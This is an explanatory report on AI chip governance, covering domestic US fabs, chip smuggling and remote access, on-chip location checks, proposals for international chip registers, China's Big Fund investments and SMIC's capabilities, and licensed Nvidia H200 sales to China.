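Production records would matter more if the government tried to account for every AI chip. About 60 dies the size of an H100's fit on one wafer, and fabs usually move wafers in lots of 25. One missing lot could therefore yield up to 1,500 processors, about twice the November threshold. Inspectors could catch such a loss by checking the number of wafers a fab started against the dies it shipped, the HBM the packager received and the processors that came out. In principle, BIS could also demand these records from TSMC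 in Taiwan as a condition of the company's access to American tools. For now, the records in Phoenix would be incomplete because AI wafers made there still go to Taiwan for packaging.

A fab in Arizona is also under American physical protection, and guards and background checks could make it harder to steal processors or add a hidden flaw to a design. But Taiwan takes security seriously too. In 2025 its prosecutors charged several people with stealing trade secrets about TSMC's 2 nanometre process.

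Domestic fabs would make the largest difference if the United States wanted something that Taiwan's government might refuse, such as a cap on the number of AI chips that anyone makes. Export controls are a poor tool for this because they regulate where chips go and who uses them, not how many a fab may produce. Congress could cap production in Arizona directly, but a cap in Taiwan would require the Taiwanese government's agreement or a threat to cut off chipmaking tools. About 90% of advanced chips still come from Taiwan, so a cap in Arizona alone would achieve very little.

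### Smuggling and remote access

Most known leaks happen long after a chip leaves the fab. *No Red Flags*, an analysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million chips if each used as much power as an H100, about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling and networking.

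The estimate relies heavily on private data, but customs statistics offer some support. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending to China. That gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it was first sent, and ordinary servers can legally take an indirect route. Prices are better evidence, since servers on the routes through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too expensive for ordinary machines but about right for a server full of AI processors. A few may have been legal, because BIS has considered licences for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, since January 2026. Still, the whole pattern is hard to explain without large-scale smuggling.

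The location of the fab makes almost no difference to a smuggler, who buys finished servers through a distributor or a company that appears to be an ordinary data centre. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of diverted chips. They do not publish their evidence, but if they are right, many of these chips reached China after passing through the United States, where American customs officers and courts had full authority.

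Pressure on sellers appears to work much faster. By early December, Nvidia had reportedly asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues also describe data centres with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips, and banks pausing related loans. Some of this may reverse once BIS starts granting licences. But the rule had these effects even though the chips are made almost entirely in Taiwan, because it worked through companies that depend on American technology.

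Export controls are weaker against remote access when the chips are in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre there and use it from abroad, because the November rule does not apply if nobody exports the chips. A processor that TSMC made in Phoenix, Amkor packaged nearby and a Chinese-owned company installed in Virginia would never come under these controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", but this one remains open. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would close it by giving BIS authority over remote use.

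### Does it help to have only a few fabs?

The number of fabs may matter more than their location, because a government that wants to know where new chips go can watch a few fabs instead of searching the world for servers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known version of this argument.

Barnett develops this into a plan. He is a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Under his plan, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track production so that new chips went only to those data centres. He considers tracking new chips much easier than finding those already sold, but warns that it would become "substantially harder" if the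 supply chain spread out.

Subsidizing fabs in Arizona, Texas, Japan and Germany probably makes AI chips only slightly harder to govern, though each new fab adds a place to watch. Leading-edge fabs are enormous, take years to build and use as much electricity as a city, so they are hard to hide. They also need ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which ASML's own engineers install and service. Going from ten such fabs to thirty would require more inspectors but would not make the fabs harder to find. TSMC's new fabs in Phoenix do not add another company to watch, and they make the same processors for the same customers.

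Dividing production among separate companies and countries would weaken concentration more. If Intel, Samsung and the Japanese company Rapidus all competed to make AI processors, a chip designer rejected by one foundry could try another. Each host government could also refuse to join a tracking scheme, or ask for something in return. Subsidies in friendly countries therefore mostly shift the concentration from Taiwan to a group of allies, as long as those allies apply the same rules. Fabs in a country that rejects the rules are a much greater threat to Barnett's plan, and American subsidies don't prevent China from building them.

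### Safeguards inside the chip

Some advocates of chip governance want to use the chips themselves for enforcement, and the simplest proposal is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the chip takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A smuggler cannot shorten that minimum, so faking a nearby location would require stealing the key from the chip.

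Location checks are feasible with existing hardware. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software to verify the location of its chips, using security features that recent models already have. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exports of controlled chips. Neither the November rule's main provisions nor the CHIPS guardrails require one.

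A domestic fab would contribute little, because Nvidia designs these features in California and a foundry in any country manufactures the design it receives. Manufacturers usually load secret keys during testing or packaging, so a secure packaging plant in Arizona might help protect them, but a fab there would not. Congress could require location checks on every Nvidia chip, wherever TSMC makes it.

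Location checks also have limits. If an owner disconnects a chip from the internet, the seller learns only that it has stopped responding. More drastic designs would shut down such a chip, but Nvidia strongly opposes "kill switches", partly because hackers might learn to use them. Foreign buyers may also distrust chips that report to an American company. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip, before any requirement for location checks existed. Nor do the checks address remote access, since a user elsewhere can run work on a chip that is in its approved location. Addressing that would require checking customers' identities or monitoring the work, and Barnett warns that chip owners may find ways to fool such monitoring.

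### Would American control make an agreement harder?

If the world ever agreed to limit advanced AI, each country would want proof that the others were complying. Sastry, Heim and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips for purposes like this. Every chip would have a unique number, and its maker and each later owner would report any transfer. A second register could list how many wafers each fab started, so inspectors could check whether the number of chips matched. The monthly reports in the November rule are a small step toward such a system, though only the US government receives them and they cover only some sales in five countries.

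American dominance of chip production could make such an agreement less likely. China would have to accept American figures for most of the world's chips, or persuade the United States to let Chinese inspectors into fabs that also make chips for the US military. The United States would have less reason to accept limits on itself while it could deny chips to others. A country that expects to be cut off will also try to make its own chips, which would be outside any register its rival controls.

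But a dominant supplier can also sell chips to countries that accept inspections and refuse those that do not, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. If two hostile blocs each made their own chips, neither could make that offer to the other, and inspectors would have two secretive supply chains to check. This reply is convincing for small and middle-sized countries, which cannot make leading-edge chips and would gain by joining. It is weaker for China, which has the money and engineers to try to make its own, and without China the agreement would be worth much less.

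The Arizona fabs play only a small part in either argument. The United States already controls much of the supply through Nvidia's designs, American tools and the foreign direct product rule, and would do so even if TSMC had never come to Phoenix. But the new fabs could be used to try out inspections. The United States could invite foreign inspectors to count wafers at one Phoenix fab before asking Taiwan, South Korea or China to accept the same.

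## China's response and the third phase of the Big Fund

China's best-known effort to make its own chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. The state created it in 2014 and has since added two larger phases, bringing the total to about 687 billion yuan. The third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, then worth $47.5 billion. That is close to the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS Act, but the fund spends its money quite differently.

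### Shares instead of grants

The Ministry of Finance is the largest investor in the third phase, with 17%. China Development Bank Capital, an arm of a state policy bank, has 10.5%, and five large state-owned banks have about 6% each, according to the Taipei Times. Most of the capital therefore comes from state banks and companies rather than the central budget.

The US government began asking for shares in return for CHIPS money only in 2025, whereas the Big Fund has bought shares from the start. The shares the Big Fund buys are often newly issued, so the money goes to the company rather than its earlier owners. For example, TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Invested in Lithographic Material Related Company* (2025) reports that Nantong Crystal, which makes quartz for photomasks (the plates that carry a chip's pattern), raised its registered capital from 300 million to 400 million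 yuan, and that a fund under the third phase took a 25% stake.

If such a company later lists on a stock exchange, the Big Fund can sell its shares and invest the proceeds elsewhere, but it loses its money if the company fails. Because the state hopes to recover most of what it spends, 344 billion yuan of share purchases is a smaller subsidy than 344 billion yuan of grants. How much smaller depends on whether the fund pays more for shares than private investors would, and outsiders usually cannot tell.

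### From fabs to tools and materials

| Phase | Capital | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| First (2014) | 138.72 billion yuan | Foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, flash-memory maker YMTC, packaging companies, toolmaker Naura |
| Second (2019) | 204.15 billion yuan | More fabs, including $1.5 billion for SMIC; stakes in YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT; about 10% for equipment and materials |
| Third (2024) | 344 billion yuan | Equipment, materials, packaging and AI chips, but also a share of a Hua Hong fab |

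The capital figures come from *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Chinese magazine Caixin. Most of the information on purchases comes from TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026).

The third phase's first investment became public only in September 2025, sixteen months after the phase was set up, according to Trivium China's *The Big Fund III to make first investment in toolmaker* (2025). The fund put 450 million yuan into a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech. The subsidiary builds hybrid bonding machines, which join chips through direct copper contacts instead of solder bumps and so allow thinner and faster memory stacks. China needs such machines to make advanced HBM, which it has not been able to buy legally since December 2024.

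Later investments also went to areas where US export controls had created gaps. The fund took an 18% stake in Anhui Juhe Microelectronics, which combines several small chips in one package. It also invested in YunSilicon, which makes networking chips for data centres, and in two designers of AI processors, TsingMicro and Beijing Aijieko Xin. TrendForce calls this a clear departure from paying for mature fabs.

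Two months later, the fund invested in a fab. Yicai's *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资至41.7亿美元* (2026) reports that a third-phase fund now holds 15% of the company behind Hua Hong's third fab in Wuxi, which will make specialty chips. The company has registered capital of $4.17 billion, so a 15% share is about $626 million (4.5 billion yuan), ten times the Piotech investment. The third phase has therefore turned away from fabs by number of deals, but probably not yet by amount invested. That could change, since most of its capital is apparently still unspent.

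### Bribery cases and share sales

In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Ding Wenwu, the Big Fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. Prosecutors indicted Lu for bribery in March 2024 (Lim, 2024, *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*). Both men were still awaiting trial in early 2026. The third phase divides its money among several managers, which makes it harder for one executive to sell access to the whole fund. One of its funds, SDIC Jixin, has 71 billion yuan for equipment and materials. Greater caution may also explain the third phase's slow start.

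Meanwhile, the Big Fund's first two phases have announced or completed sales of shares in at least five companies since February 2026, mostly in small amounts. For instance, they planned to sell up to 3% of a Shanghai wafer maker in which they held 15.49%. Caixin interpreted the sales as a sign that a decade of subsidies was ending and that companies would have to survive on their own.

It seems premature to conclude that the Big Fund is leaving the chip industry. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's largest foundry (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC issued shares worth 40.6 billion yuan to the fund and four other investors in exchange for their 49% of a Beijing subsidiary. The fund swapped a stake that was hard to sell for listed shares, which it can sell after a lock-up period, normally 12 months.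 It appears to be freeing up money to reinvest.

### Local subsidies, buying rules and minerals

The Big Fund is only part of the state's support. City-backed investors in Wuxi are paying $834 million for 20% of the same Hua Hong fab, after putting 5.8 billion yuan into the previous one, according to *Wuxi Pours 6 Billion Yuan into Massive Huahong Chip Expansion* (2026). Together with the Big Fund and a state policy-finance vehicle, these investors own 49% of the project. The insurer China Life planned to supply nearly all the money for a new 5 billion yuan chip fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). A State Council policy of August 2020 also allows companies making chips at 28 nanometres or below to pay no corporate income tax for ten years.

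The worst failures have been projects funded by local governments. The Wuhan government backed Wuhan Hongxin, which began building a fab in 2018 and hoped to rival TSMC. It closed in June 2021 without having sold a chip, after fraud left it far short of funds.

Beijing also creates demand for Chinese suppliers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. In December it reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, although the government had not published the rule. These measures cost the state little, and they give Chinese toolmakers fabs that use their machines every day and report problems, which money alone cannot provide.

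China's mineral controls put pressure on other countries but do not help it make chips. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, one day after BIS added HBM to its controls. The pressure seems to have worked. In November 2025, when China suspended controls on critical minerals for a year, the United States cut tariffs and delayed restrictions on Chinese subsidiaries, according to the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a German think tank.

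### What Chinese fabs can make

SMIC surprised American officials in 2023 by making a 7 nanometre phone chip for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. The older deep ultraviolet machines it used cannot print such fine lines in one exposure, so SMIC split a layer's pattern into several coarser patterns and printed them one after another. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that TSMC made its early 7 nanometre chips the same way.

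The method is slow and wasteful. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a machine processes about a quarter as many wafers, and each extra exposure is another chance to misalign the pattern and ruin some of the chips. TSMC switched to EUV for these reasons. In December 2025 the research firm TechInsights found that SMIC had improved its process again for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip but was still well short of the 5 nanometre processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020. TSMC now sells 2 nanometre chips.

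Volume is harder to establish because SMIC does not publish its output of advanced wafers. BIS's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Neither figure measures SMIC's output well, since Huawei was also using dies that TSMC had unknowingly made for it. Morgan Stanley estimated that Chinese suppliers met 41% of the country's demand for AI chips in 2025, up from 10% in 2020. But that share also rises when Nvidia sells less in China, even if Huawei makes no more chips.

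HBM may limit China's production of AI chips more than SMIC does. CSIS reports that when the American ban on HBM sales to China began, Huawei's best AI processors still used Samsung's HBM2E, a type that Chinese companies had not yet mastered. CXMT is the obvious replacement for Samsung. China's share of the world memory market has risen from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly because of CXMT, but MERICS says the company mainly makes older types of DRAM and describes its HBM as an ambition. Huawei said in September 2025 that its next AI chips would use HBM of its own design. No reliable public figures show how much HBM either company makes.

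Chinese toolmakers have gained faster. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a sales ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net, in which Naura rose from eighth in 2022 to fifth in 2025. AMEC, which makes etching machines, came 13th. Naura's place is debatable, because the American company KLA reports much higher revenue than brokers estimated for Naura but is not ranked above it. The upward trend is clear enough, but the ranking mainly reflects heavy buying by Chinese fabs.

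Lithography is the main exception. Shanghai Microelectronics, China's main lithography company, came 20th in the ranking and admits it is a generation behind ASML. In September 2025 SMIC was testing a deep ultraviolet machine from a Chinese start-up called Yuliangsheng, but volume production can come years after a test. SMIC can wait, because Chinese companies bought roughly 230 of ASML's better deep ultraviolet machines between 2023 and 2025, by the analyst Gregory Allen's count. These machines should let SMIC make more 7 nanometre chips for years, but SMIC will not be able to use them to make chips much below 5 nanometres at a reasonable cost.

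China needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to make the most advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted the machine to make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took well over a decade to get from its first prototypes to machines that fabs could use every day.

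### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores and found that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3. The gap varies by skill, and in October the research group Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

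Chinese companies do not train only on Chinese chips, so the three-month gap does not mean that Chinese chips are also only a few months behind. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The article does not say what the signs are. An export lawyer it cites thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China, which was legal before the November rule. If so, the gap partly measures how well Chinese companies could get around the controls.

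Chinese developers can also copy published methods and train on the answers of American models, which takes far less computing power than discovering everything themselves. And a benchmark tests only one finished model. A country with a tenth of America's chips might still train one excellent model by concentrating them on it, but it would have few left for other experiments or for serving hundreds of millions of users, where a shortage would probably show up first. The gap between Chinese and American models might widen later if the November rule does cut off data centres abroad.

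### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

China was trying to build its own chip industry before the US export controls, which weakens critics' common claim that the controls pushed it into doing so. It founded the Big Fund in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List and eight years before it imposed controls on the whole country. By then China was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. Its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a target of 70% self-sufficiency, and the chipmakers YMTC and CXMT were both founded in 2016.

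The weaker claim that the controls sped up an existing effort is more plausible. The fund's growth is poor evidence for it. The third phase is 69% larger than the second, but the second was already 47% larger than the first, and a new phase has arrived every five years. The behaviour of private companies is better evidence. Before 2022 Alibaba had little reason to buy AI chips from Huawei because it could buy better ones from Nvidia. Linghao Bao, an analyst at Trivium China, told Lim that the controls made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives".

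Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, made the same argument, saying that Chinese chip companies were doing well because Nvidia had been forced out of the market, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*. Chinese experts told the state-run Global Times that tighter controls could prompt more homegrown innovation, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech*. Both Huang and the experts had an interest in persuading Washington to relax the controls. China's government has also repeatedly asked the United States to lift them, which suggests it doesn't think they help Chinese chipmakers.

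US controls on chips may have sped up China's industry somewhat, while controls on chipmaking tools have almost certainly slowed it. When the United States blocks sales of AI processors, Huawei gains customers, revenue and engineers who learn to write software for its chips. When it blocks EUV machines, Chinese toolmakers also gain customers, but SMIC loses the means to make a competitive processor, and no Chinese supplier can yet replace the machines.

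### Selling China some chips

Selling American processors to China might hold Huawei back. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with Nvidia's software, and the more they write, the harder it is to switch. Huawei would have less money for research and fewer customers to find its bugs, and Washington could still threaten to cut off supply later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology.

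BIS adopted a version of this idea in a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, falls within these limits, but the faster B200 does not.

Wilson Sonsini lists the conditions for selling the chips to China. The exporter must show that the order will not delay deliveries to American customers or take foundry capacity from them. It may sell China at most half the total computing power it has shipped to customers in the United States, so if Nvidia had sold a million H200s at home, it could sell 500,000 to China. The buyer may not be a military user and must keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. The rule covers only exports from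 the United States, so a chip from Taiwan must first pass through the country, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each shipment and the government collects its 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held up the imports. The H200 brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the next quarter. On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

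Two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were by then in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would pay for only about 90,000 chips at the price of about $27,000 each that Reuters had reported earlier. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sold, or the sources may have been wrong. If the sources were right, Beijing was holding back as many H200s as the number of 910C chips Huawei had planned to make in all of 2026, and each H200 has about a quarter more computing power than a 910C.

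Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. Beijing has been consistent about this, and even blocked a gaming chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia beat expectations again but the China question still looms*. The policy hurts Chinese companies because they are short of computing power now and Huawei cannot yet make up the difference.

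Opponents of the sales wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power and preserve America's lead in AI. Each H200 adds to China's computing power once installed, whereas any benefit from Chinese dependence on American chips comes years later. China can also use imports as a stopgap. MERICS thinks the H200s could relieve the immediate shortage while speeding up Chinese chip development. The few imports Beijing has allowed fit this pattern. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, enough to train a serious model but too few to take the market from Huawei.

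Beijing's refusal supports one part of Huang's case, that unrestricted sales would slow Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia's chips posed no threat to Huawei, China would have had little reason to turn them away during a shortage. Huang was probably right on this point, but an American licence cannot bring about unrestricted sales when China's government decides how many chips its companies may import.
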